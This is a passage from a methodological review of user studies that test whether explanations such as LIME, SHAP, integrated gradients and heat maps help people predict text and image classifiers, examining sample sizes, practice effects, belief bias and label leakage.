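The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies of explanations, notes that some of those studies apply it. With twenty comparisons, the threshold drops from .05 to .0025, and neither .014 nor .032 passes. Counting twenty may be too strict, since the analysis uses every response twice. But counting only the ten comparisons by dataset gives a threshold of .005, and LIME's p-value of .014 is still above it. If those ten comparisons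 were independent and no explanation method had an effect, the chance of at least one p-value as low as .014 would be about 13%.

Neither result is therefore strong evidence for its method. Both effects could still be real, because a strict correction also discards real effects, and nine of the ten changes by dataset are positive. Students probably did get somewhat better between the two rounds, but it's less clear that the explanations caused the improvement.

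### Explanation or practice

Hase and Bansal write that any improvement in the second round of the forward test is due only to the explanations. This is true only if students would have scored the same on a second attempt without them. Every student received explanations before or during the second round, so the experiment did not measure how students would have scored on a second attempt alone. By the end of that round of the forward test, students had also studied the 16 examples twice and considered each test question twice.

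Research on ability tests gives some reason for concern. The review *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports that people do better when they retake a test, with average effect sizes of 0.37 to 0.42 for identical questions and 0.22 to 0.23 for a different version. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* attributes the difference to memory for the answers, and suggests that familiar questions also make people less anxious. These effects may not carry over fully to a simulation test. The 2020 paper describes no feedback on students' predictions, so a student who remembered an earlier answer wouldn't have known whether it was right.

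Weighted by each method's number of responses, accuracy in the forward test changed by an average of −0.1 points, so practice can't have helped much there unless the explanations did equal harm or tiredness cancelled it out. In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five methods, by an average of 6.1 points. That is about 2.7 standard errors from zero if the five groups are treated as independent, which they aren't quite, since they answered the same questions. This general rise is the best-supported pattern in the data, but the design can't show what caused it. In discussing prototypes, Hase and Bansal suggest that explanations may help only when they appear beside the input. A second look at the same pair of sentences could also have raised everyone's score.

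A control group that answered the questions twice without explanations would have settled this. *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* describes a standard design in which one group takes both tests without the treatment, to measure the effect of taking the first test. Hase and Bansal would have needed two more groups, one for each dataset, in addition to their ten. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) included a group that went through the same training without explanations.

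Hase and Bansal checked for a related problem, regression to the mean. A group that happens to do badly in the first round will tend to improve in the second, whatever happens in between. The largest gains came from groups that had started above the average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it, so regression to the mean probably doesn't account for the main results.

### How small a gain the study could detect

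Suppose people with one kind of explanation predict the classifier correctly 65% of the time and people with a better kind 70% of the time. By convention, a study should have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its statistical power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive. With independent responses, each group then needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl(0.65 \times 0.35 + 0.70 \times 0.30\bigr)}{(0.70 - 0.65)^2} \approx 1{,}370$$

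where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 responses for each method in each column of their results.

This calculation is only a guide because the study's design differs from its assumptions in two respects. The same students answered the same questions before and after seeing explanations, which makes each response more informative. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues explain that the standard test for paired results uses only the items where the two results differ. If explanations changed whether a student was right on a quarter of the questions, about 780 responses would be enough to detect a five-point gain.

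The other difference weakens the study. One student's answers resemble each other, so 60 answers from one person provide less information than single answers from 60 people. Each test had at most 64 questions, and students who took a second test got a different dataset and method, so LIME's 179 responses on the income records probably came from about three students. If one of them was good at reading weighted sums, the result for LIME would look much better than it should.

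Hase and Bansal calculated the reported confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the students and the questions, so the intervals account for differences among both. A true gain must be about 1.43 times the half-width of its interval to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.[^2] The half-widths run from 7.91 to 13.25 points, so the study could reliably detect only gains of at least about 11 to 19 points, depending on the method and the test. To test reliably for five-point gains, it would have needed roughly 1,000 to 3,300 responses per method, from correspondingly more students and questions. The simple formula's 1,370 falls within that range.

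[^2]: The half-width is 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, a gain needs to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or about 1.43 half-widths (2.80 / 1.96). The number of responses needed to detect a five-point gain with that power is the actual number multiplied by (1.43 × half-width / 5)².

Even these figures may be optimistic. Three students are too few to show how much students differ, and resampling the same three understates the variation between them by about a third on average. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to analysing grouped data, warns that most methods find far too many significant effects when only a few groups received the treatment. The guide deals with comparisons between treated and untreated groups, while each student in this experiment served as their own comparison, but having so few students raises the same concern.

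Low power also means that significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect, as Card and colleagues point out for small studies. The interval for LIME was ± 8.83 points, so only an estimated gain above about 8.8 points could be significant. If the true gain were five points, the study would have had about a one-in-five chance of a significant result, and any significant gain would have been at least about 1.8 times the true one. So LIME may well help people predict a classifier's output on tabular data, but the estimated gain of 11 points is probably too high.

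Small samples without a stated reason were normal in this field. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) found that 88% of 220 user studies of explanations published between 2012 and 2022 gave no justification for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, a calculation like the one above but done before collecting the data. Card and colleagues found a similar problem in studies where people rate the output of language systems. They judged the most common design at one major conference in 2019, with three raters and 100 items, too small to detect anything but a large difference.

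### What "no clear gain" means

Hase and Bansal caution that their intervals are wide, and that some of the methods may work even though the study did not measure their effects precisely enough to show it. LIME's change on reviews, for example, was +0.99 points, with an interval from −8.6 to +10.6. That range includes both a loss of several points and a gain large enough to be useful.

The experiment also doesn't show how the methods rank. On tabular data, LIME's gain is significant and the composite's is close to zero, but the difference between them is 10.9 points with a standard error of roughly 7, which is not significant. The gains from LIME and anchors on the income records differ by about six points, which is also not significant.

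On reviews, the experiment is good evidence that none of these explanations gave students a firm grasp of how the classifier behaves, at least after 16 examples. Students started at 62.7%, so they could have improved by about 37 points. The highest upper bound of any interval was 14.9 points, for the composite, so probably none of the five methods closed even half of that gap. On the income records, LIME might have closed more than half, because its interval extends to 20 points out of a possible 29.

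Those 16 examples may have been part of the problem. Some students told Hase and Bansal that they had trouble remembering what they had learned when making predictions, and the rules did not allow them to look back. A student could have understood an explanation and then forgotten it. Hase and Bansal also chose not to use the procedures that LIME and anchors have for picking a set of examples that covers many kinds of input, because the decision boundary and prototype methods have no equivalent. This made the comparison fair but may have put LIME and anchors at a disadvantage in the forward test.

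A null result in the forward test could therefore mean that the explanations were wrong about the classifier, that students didn't understand them, or that students understood them but forgot them. Arora and colleagues cite the memory problem as a reason for changing the procedure. They gave participants one test question after every two training examples, and let them edit a review and see how the classifier's output changed.

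## Explanations of text classifiers tested again, 2021–2025

Participants in the 2020 text experiment forgot what the explanations had taught them and already had their own opinions about whether a film review was positive. When Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment, they addressed both problems by choosing a task that people are bad at and letting participants experiment on the classifier.

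### A classifier that participants could experiment on

The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people get right only about 60% of the time. One target model, a logistic regression (a linear model with one coefficient per word), was correct on 87.8% of reviews. The other, a neural language model called BERT that was adapted to the task, was correct on 89.8%.

In the training phase, participants read a review and guessed the classifier's output. They then saw the output, the classifier's confidence and, unless they were in a control group, the review with its influential words highlighted. Next they had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident or changed its output. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not invent a complaint about the staff. The output, confidence and highlights updated as they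 typed. The test phase was the same but without the highlights. Each participant worked through 20 training reviews interleaved with 10 test reviews. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the classifier's output on about 225 texts, compared with 16 in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

Arora and colleagues divided 173 crowd workers into seven groups of about 25. For the linear model, one group saw no explanations and another saw the model's coefficients as highlights. For BERT, the explanations included LIME and integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient at points between a neutral reference input and the actual text. The researchers also trained a linear "student" model to copy BERT's outputs on 13,700 further hotel reviews, and it matched BERT on 88.2% of them. One group saw the student's coefficients as highlights, and another saw the same highlights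 plus a list of the 20 words that pushed the student hardest towards each class.

| Classifier | Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Test reviews flipped | Average cut in confidence on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear | Its own coefficients | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
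| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT | Student's coefficients | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT | Student's coefficients and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved participants' guesses. The estimated gain was 2.3 points from the linear model's coefficients (95% interval −2.1 to 6.7) and 3.4 points from the student's coefficients (−2.0 to 8.8), the largest of any explanation. Someone who ignored the classifier and judged the reviews with 60% accuracy would agree with either model about 58% of the time, if their errors were unrelated to the model's. All seven groups scored within five points of that, so participants seem to have learned very little that helped them predict.

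The scores include guesses from both phases, because participants always guessed before they saw any explanation of that review. This order rules out label leakage. However, participants had seen few or no explanations at the start of the session, so including those early guesses would make a gain that appeared only towards the end look smaller than it was.

Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than Hase and Bansal's, and there are good reasons to agree. Participants in Arora's study had far more contact with the classifier and less to remember. The linear model's coefficients are also necessarily accurate, yet participants who saw them still guessed barely above chance.

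This result doesn't extend to all linear models, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants predicted one with two visible coefficients quite well. The text classifier, by contrast, had a coefficient for every word in its vocabulary. Participants saw only the coefficients for words in their training reviews, and to predict the classifier's output on a new review, they would have had to remember dozens of coefficients and add them up.

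### Changing the output instead of predicting it

Editing a review requires less knowledge than predicting its classification. A participant who knows that a certain word pushes the classifier towards "fake" can delete that word without knowing how the classifier weighs the rest of the review. The editing task is close to counterfactual simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it.

Participants who had seen the word list flipped BERT's output on 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% in the control group. The estimated difference was 18.7 points, with an interval from 10.8 to 26.6. They had also memorised some of the list, since about 18% of their insertions in the test phase contained one of its words. The student's highlights alone gave a smaller improvement that was not significant at the 5% level. Integrated gradients helped only while the highlights were visible, and LIME did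 not help in either phase.

During training, participants who saw the linear model's coefficients flipped 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% in the control group. Most of this effect disappeared in the test phase, though these participants still cut the model's confidence by about three points more than the control group. Arora and colleagues describe this difference as significant at the 5% level, but the interval in their table runs from −0.2 to 6.0, so the evidence is weak.

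The group with the word list was the best at changing BERT's output but slightly worse than the control group at predicting it. The editing score shows that participants learned some true facts about the model, though the list would have seemed useless if the study had measured only simulation gain. Those facts were not enough to predict the model's output, because a person who has memorised forty words can change a classifier's output without knowing much about how it treats an ordinary review.

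The edits also show that participants used the explanations. The most strongly highlighted fifth of the words in each review received between 32% and 49% of all edits, depending on the method and the kind of edit. LIME's highlights received the largest share of first substitutions, 67%. But changing the words that LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than changing those highlighted by integrated gradients or the student model.

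### Belief bias

Fake reviews suited this experiment because participants had few opinions about them. On most text tasks, people have strong opinions and tend to answer accordingly. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, connect this to belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by whether it fits one's beliefs instead of by its logic. In a classic kind of experiment, people judge arguments such as "All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly." This argument is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly.

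In a simulation study, belief bias leads people to give the answer they think is true, which scores well when the model is accurate. González and colleagues add that time pressure makes the bias worse, and that crowd workers are under constant time pressure because they earn more per hour by working faster.

They doubt that Hase and Bansal's design solves the problem. They think a few explained examples can't teach people to predict a model on new inputs unless the task is very easy, and that people who haven't learned the model fall back on their own beliefs. They also object that the test differs from the training because it withholds explanations, and that every student did the round without explanations first. Balancing by correctness doesn't stop people from giving the true label, and their answers can then hide anything they learned from the explanations.

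González and colleagues instead included a model whose behaviour no one would expect. Their models answered questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. One was an accurate version of BERT. Another was trained to find the last word of the question and select the first place where it appears in the passage, which is nearly always a wrong answer. They also used passages with an added distractor sentence, which can fool a model but not a human reader. The 123 crowd workers guessed the model's answers and saw the actual answer after each guess. Separate groups saw no highlights, the ten words that scored highest under integrated gradients, or the ten that scored highest under plain gradients.

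The table shows how often participants gave the model's answer, with the share of true answers in brackets.

| Model and passages | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, original | 45% (46%) | 84% (88%) | 79% (81%) |
| Accurate, with distractor | 38% (48%) | 52% (35%) | 49% (60%) |
| Last-word, original | 16% (48%) | 58% (22%) | 69% (6%) |
| Last-word, with distractor | 12% (34%) | 63% (18%) | 72% (15%) |

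Without highlights, participants never worked out the last-word rule, even though they saw the model's answer to every question. They gave the true answer three times as often as the model's answer. With highlights, they predicted the model's answer far more often, and all the gains are statistically significant except the one for plain gradients on the accurate model with distractors. The ranking of the methods also depended on the model. Integrated gradients did better on the accurate model with the original passages, while plain gradients did 11 points better on the last-word model.

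These are the largest gains in any human test discussed so far, but they are hard to interpret. As agreement with the accurate model rose, so did the share of true answers, from 46% to 88% with integrated gradients. The highlights evidently helped people find the right answer in the passage, which was usually the model's answer too. That can't explain the gains on the last-word model, where true answers became rarer. But participants saw highlights on the same passage they were asked about, and the method had chosen those words for their influence on where the model's answer began and ended. Participants could have picked the answer from among the ten highlighted words without working out the model's rule.

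González and colleagues argue that showing ten words instead of only the answer limits this. The response times are ambiguous. On the last-word model's original passages, participants took 16.8 seconds per question with integrated gradients and 33.9 seconds without highlights, which looks like copying. With plain gradients they took 32.6 seconds and did better. A few final questions without highlights would have shown whether participants had learned the rule.

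Their other suggested remedies are clearer instructions, pay that rewards accuracy over speed, and fictitious subject matter, like the alien's meals in the study by Lage and colleagues. Telling people to set their beliefs aside is probably not enough. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023) repeatedly warned their 241 participants to simulate the model rather than use their own criteria. They followed the four phases of Hase and Bansal's forward test, with 20 examples and 10 test reviews. The model judged whether an Amazon review was really about chocolate bars.

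One group saw words that are frequent in normal reviews of the product. Another saw the five most influential words according to SHAP, an attribution method that averages each word's effect over many combinations of words. The last group read justifications of the target model's outputs written by GPT-3, a language model that had no access to the target model. Accuracy changed by −3.4, −0.5 and +0.4 points respectively. The researchers suspect that some participants judged the reviews by their own standards anyway.

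With around 80 people in each group, this study measured the average change much more precisely than the 2020 experiment did. The spread reported by Novoa-Paradela and colleagues implies 95% intervals of roughly −3.4 to +2.4 points for SHAP and −2.8 to +3.6 for GPT-3, so gains of five points are unlikely on these ten reviews. Everyone answered the same ten, so the intervals don't cover the chance that other reviews would have given a different result. Participants started at 70% to 76%, and the researchers balanced the reviews by class but not by correctness, so participants probably got much of their score from common sense about chocolate bars.

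Belief bias also affects explanations of tabular data. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) compared SHAP with LIME. In a trial run for the study, participants saw feature names such as "crime rate" and relied on what the names suggested instead of the explanation.

### The explanation people liked best

In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) compromised between Hase and Bansal's design, which avoids leakage, and that of González and colleagues, which makes the model easier to learn. They kept the four phases of the 2020 forward test but chose pairs of documents with similar explanations, so that participants studied the explanation of one document and predicted the detector's output on the other.

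The target models were three detectors that classify a text as written by a person or a machine. The 36 participants were students with a background in computer science, and 27 of them had never worked with explanation methods. Each participant saw one detector and one kind of explanation, so 12 people used each method. They each made predictions about 18 documents before and after seeing the explanations. They also rated every explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it helped them understand why the detector made its decision.

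| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | .006 | 3.60 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 | 2.57 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | .551 | 3.06 |

Participants liked LIME best and gave it the highest rating when asked whether the information would help them predict the detector's behaviour. But they did worse after seeing it, and no other method had a significant effect. LIME had also received the highest ratings in the 2020 experiment, but Hase and Bansal found no clear relationship there between ratings and accuracy.

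Schoenegger and colleagues had no group that repeated the test without explanations, but this matters less for a loss than for a gain, because practice would normally raise scores and tiredness should have affected the anchors and SHAP groups as well. The p-value of .006 would remain significant after correction for testing three methods, but it is probably too small because the test treats 216 answers from only 12 people as independent. Accuracy with LIME fell for all three detectors, although none of the falls was significant by itself.

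An automatic check may explain the loss. Schoenegger and colleagues built documents out of human-written and machine-written sentences and ran the detectors on them. If a detector called a document machine-written, a good explanation should give its highest score to a word from a machine-written sentence. SHAP did so 69.2% of the time, LIME 54.6% and random scores 56.5%. By this measure, LIME's highlights were no better than chance, and participants who believed them would have been misled about how the detectors worked. The researchers suggest that the length of the explanations may also have mattered, since LIME listed ten words while SHAP scored every word.

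The study balanced the documents by the detector's output, not by whether that output was correct. One detector was right on 99% of the documents, so there were almost no errors to balance. Someone who recognised ChatGPT's style could have predicted that detector's output well without learning anything about it, so the starting scores are hard to interpret. The comparison between explanation methods is more reliable, because people with the same detector saw the same documents whichever explanation they received.

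### Tests that found large gains

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, reported clear gains for a different kind of explanation. Their classifier, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts without anyone labelling them. Each concept is a pattern that responds to certain words, and the classifier adds up the weighted concepts to choose a class. During training, a language model tries to summarise each concept from examples and to mark the relevant words in new texts. Training then adjusts the classifier so that its concepts fit those markings better. A reader sees the highlighted words for each concept and how much the concept contributed to each class.

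The human test used 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. ECO-Concept's explanations raised accuracy from 80.8% without explanations to 98.3% on the beer reviews, and from 70.8% to 86.7% on the news articles, which have four possible classes. Explanations from three other concept-based methods also raised accuracy, to 83.3–96.7% on the beer reviews and 78.3–83.3% on the news articles.

The test falls well short of the standard Hase and Bansal had set five years earlier. Participants saw the explanation of the same text they had to make a prediction about. Since the classifier outputs the class with the largest total of concept contributions, showing those contributions nearly reveals the answer. Participants never studied the model's outputs without explanations. The round without explanations always came first, and Sun and colleagues say that participants classified the texts in that round,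 rather than predicting the model's output. The researchers also did not balance the sample between the model's correct and incorrect outputs. They chose texts on which every method was 80% to 90% accurate, so someone who always knew the true label would have scored in that range. The 98.3% is higher, so the explanations did convey something about the model's mistakes, but explanations that simply revealed the model's answer would do the same.

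The study is too small to rank the methods. Three of its 24 participants answered each question, giving 60 answers per method on each dataset. ECO-Concept's score of 98.3% means 59 correct answers, and the next-best method's 96.7% means 58. On the news articles, the gap was two answers.

Smaller studies have similar problems. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) tested 10 people and *InterroLang* (2023) tested six, four of whom had written the paper. Both showed the explanation alongside the text for which people had to predict the model's output. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), which studied a retail forecasting model, had no baseline because it asked only people who saw explanations to make predictions, after early testers without them found the questions confusing. Showing SHAP scores on the tested input is especially risky because they add up to the model's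 prediction by definition, as *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out.

*Outcome-Explorer* (2021) also reported a gain, using an interactive display of the causal links between the variables in a decision model. People using the display made an average of 3.00 changes to variables that had no effect on the outcome, compared with 5.68 for people using SHAP. Like the editing exercise with hotel reviews, this measures people's ability to act on a model, not to predict it. Because the comparison is with another explanation, it doesn't show how people would have done with none.

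In *RankSHAP* (2024), 30 participants saw word scores for a model that ranks passages by relevance, and one of their tasks was to put the passages in order. Some participants saw random scores. Their orderings still agreed with the model's at 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order, and the researchers suspect that they relied on what they already knew about the topics. Participants who saw scores from RankSHAP, the paper's own method, did at least 30.9% better than those who saw other scores. More of these studies could include a group with random explanations. Such a group does the same reading and tasks as the other groups, so its results show how much of their performance comes from prior beliefs and from simply having something to look at.

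## Heat maps on images, 2019–2023

In the text experiments, participants had to read and remember explanations made of words and numbers. Heat maps on images should be easier to use, because people process images much faster than text (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*).

In a typical image study, participants see photographs, each with the classifier's output and a heat map marking the pixels that contributed most to that output. They then predict the classifier's output on new photographs without heat maps. Suppose the classifier distinguishes wolves from huskies, and the heat maps highlight snow in every photograph it labels "wolf". Participants may conclude that the classifier relies on snow, and should then predict "wolf" for a husky standing in snow. A comparison group does the same task without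 ever seeing heat maps.

Several studies changed this design by showing participants a heat map of the image they were asked about. This can reveal the answer, but it also means participants don't have to apply what they learned from one image to another.

### Heat maps on the tested image

Biessmann and Refiano showed 62 people photographs of angry and happy faces, revealing only the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest for a classifier's output. The visible share rose in ten steps from 5% to 60% of the image, and at each step participants answered "anger", "happiness" or "I don't know". The three methods were the plain gradient, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer, back to the pixels. Participants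 recognised the emotion most accurately with guided backpropagation and least accurately with the plain gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible.

This ranking shows which method picks out the most expressive parts of a face, but not which best explains the classifier, because participants named the emotion instead of predicting the classifier's output. There was also no comparison group, such as one shown randomly chosen pixels. The classifier was right on only 59% of the faces, slightly less than the 61% it would have scored by always answering "happiness", so people could hardly have done well by learning its rule.

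When the classifier was wrong, participants gave its wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that intuitive explanations lead people to copy a model's mistakes. The difference may have arisen partly because participants answered "I don't know" less often with this method, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, asked people to predict a classifier's output, but only on images it had misclassified. Each crowd worker saw an ImageNet photograph with its correct label, was told that an algorithm had misidentified it, and had to pick the algorithm's label from five options. The other four options were random labels from the remaining ImageNet classes, so knowing the correct label did not help by itself.

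Some workers also saw five heat maps of the photograph. Three came from a method that searches for a part of the image, limited to 20%, 40% or 50% of the pixels, that is enough to keep the output stable. One came from Grad-CAM, which uses the activity of the network's last convolutional layer to coarsely map the regions that raise a class's score. The other came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

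In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with heat maps and 81% without. Most workers took part in both conditions, and the conditions used different photographs. The second experiment corrected both faults by showing the same 200 new photographs to two separate groups of workers. With 1,000 answers per group, accuracy was 63% with heat maps and 73% without (p < 0.01).

Shen and Huang sorted the classifier's errors into types and found that the loss came mostly from two of them. When the classifier had confused two things that look alike, workers' accuracy in the second experiment was 66% with heat maps and 84% without. When it had relied on the surroundings, such as calling a bathroom scene a "shower curtain", their accuracy was 41% with heat maps and 59% without. Label leakage can't explain a loss, and a more likely explanation is that heat maps distract people from looking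 for the option that resembles the photograph, which works well when the other options are random. Since workers saw all five maps at once, the study can't show whether any one of them would have helped.

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. They tested four methods, two that draw heat maps and two that match parts of an image to learned prototypes. In the main task, participants saw a photograph with explanations for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct. For the heat-map methods, they also picked the class they thought the classifier had chosen. The researchers left out the class names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Most tests used photographs of 200 bird species.

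One of the heat-map methods, BagNet, is a classifier that adds up evidence for each class from small patches of the image and outputs the class with the highest total. Its heat maps display that evidence, so participants only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue. On the bird photographs, they identified BagNet's output 50.4% of the time when it was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. With Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary classifier, the figures were 69.2% and 53.6%. Kim and colleagues think the BagNet maps for the top few classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

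The study compares these scores with guessing because participants who saw neither class names nor heat maps could only have guessed. The scores therefore measure how much people could read off the maps, not whether people learned anything about the classifier from them. In another task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On average, participants still said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on how much was at stake.

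The results for prototypes are less certain because Kim and colleagues simplified those explanations for crowd workers. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the scores these models use and shows the prototypes separated by class, though many of the models don't separate them that way.

### Heat maps on the examples only

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether heat maps of example images help people predict a model's output on other images. The model labelled the objects in photographs. Each of the 64 participants saw 14 test images, without heat maps, and predicted whether the model would detect a cat (or, in half the images, a horse). With each test image, they saw 12 similar images and the model's results on them: six correct detections, three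 misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP heat maps of these examples. The examples stayed on the screen while participants made their predictions.

Participants who saw heat maps predicted the model's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one extra correct answer per 14 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported spread, is about 0 to 11 percentage points. Showing the model's numerical scores for its ten most likely labels had no significant effect.

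Alqaraawi and colleagues consider 60.7% accuracy low. Participants would have scored 71% by always predicting that the model would report the animal, because it did so in ten of the 14 test images, six times correctly and four times falsely. They expected the model to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Even participants who saw heat maps correctly predicted its output for only 49.2% of its false alarms and 43.8% of its misses.

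The heat maps did change which features participants thought mattered to the model. Among those who saw heat maps, 83.9% of the features they listed were things that a heat map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% among the others. But someone who knows that the model responds to a horse's legs still doesn't know whether it will detect a horse whose legs are hidden. A heat map also can't highlight properties of the whole image, such as contrast, and Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that it may draw attention away from them.

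### A measure of usefulness

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the largest of these experiments and gave the simulation test a formal score. They define the usefulness of an explanation method after a person has studied $K$ examples as

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output on a new image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied the $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied the same examples without them. A ratio of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and 1.2 means they raised accuracy by a fifth. Colin and colleagues measured this ratio after 5, 10 and 15 examples and combined the results into one score, Utility, which is the area under the curve. In their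 tables, Utility equals the average of the three ratios.

Utility uses the same two accuracies as simulation gain but divides them instead of subtracting. This makes scores from different tasks look more comparable than they are. If people without explanations are right 75% of the time, the highest possible score is 1.33, while a baseline of 60% allows a score of up to 1.67.

Each session had five examples, followed by a test on seven new images without heat maps. Participants could look back at the examples during the test. Each person took part in only one condition, so the comparison group went through as many sessions as the others. Colin and colleagues chose this design to avoid the practice effects they criticise in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

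The researchers also included a control group that saw heat maps unrelated to the classifier. These maps came from a model of human vision and marked the parts of the photograph that people were most likely to look at. If explanations worked only by making people pay more attention, these maps would have helped too.

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people recruited online. They excluded those who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or any of three checks in which a test image was one of the examples still on the screen. The analysis covers 723 people, about 30 for each of the eight conditions in three scenarios:

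- Detecting a bias. The classifier distinguishes huskies from wolves but goes by the background. Participants saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs.
- Learning an expert's strategy. The classifier distinguishes leaves of two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. Colin and colleagues did not balance these by correctness, because they did not expect crowd workers to know any botany.
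- Understanding errors. The classifier is a standard network trained on ImageNet that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the outputs shown were wrong.

The table gives the Utility scores. Bold marks the scores significantly better than the group without heat maps, after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (eye-catching regions) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
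| Gradient (saliency) | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the class score drops.

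Heat maps clearly helped people predict the biased classifier. Averaged over the three sessions, accuracy rose from 61.6% without heat maps to 82.5% with Grad-CAM. Guessing the true label would score only 50% on this test, and participants saw no heat maps during the test itself. This is the best evidence in these studies that attribution can teach people how a model behaves. But the rule was very simple, since the heat maps only had to show that the classifier looked at the background.

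The plain gradient, one of the two least useful methods for the huskies and wolves, raised accuracy on the leaves from 75.2% to 84.8%. Colin and colleagues suggest that the scale of the relevant feature explains the reversal. Grad-CAM and occlusion produce coarse maps, which suit a feature as large as the background, while the plain gradient produces fine but noisy maps, which suit the veins and edges of a leaf. If they are right, a method's usefulness depends on what the classifier has learned, so a user who doesn't know that yet can't tell which method to choose. SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant gain in both scenarios.

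No heat map helped with the foxes. Participants averaged 59.9% without heat maps and 60.0% with the best one, the plain gradient. With about 30 people giving 21 answers each, the 95% interval on that difference is at least ±5 points, so the experiment can't rule out a small gain, but it does rule out one as large as that on the biased classifier. The earlier study of visual question answering also found that heat maps did not help people predict the model's answers.

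Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their evidence is weak. The eye-catching maps scored slightly below 1 on the huskies and the foxes and slightly above it on the leaves, and they report no significant difference from the group without heat maps. Still, the control makes it unlikely that the gains came from extra attention alone.

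### Automatic scores and usefulness

If an automatic score could predict which explanations help people, researchers wouldn't need to recruit participants. The usual candidates are faithfulness scores. To compute the deletion score, for example, a program removes the pixels that a heat map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how fast the classifier's confidence falls. A fast fall means those pixels mattered to the output.

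Colin and colleagues compared the deletion score, a measure of faithfulness, with Utility for all six methods in all three scenarios. The heat maps were about as faithful on the foxes as elsewhere, so faithfulness didn't explain why they failed there. Where heat maps helped, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. The two measures were weakly related, and the relation was, if anything, negative. Two other faithfulness scores predicted usefulness no better.

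This result shows that a better deletion score is no reason to expect a larger simulation gain, which is a problem for a field that compares new methods mainly by such scores. It doesn't mean that an explanation can be useful without being faithful, because there are only 18 data points and all six methods are established and depend on the classifier.

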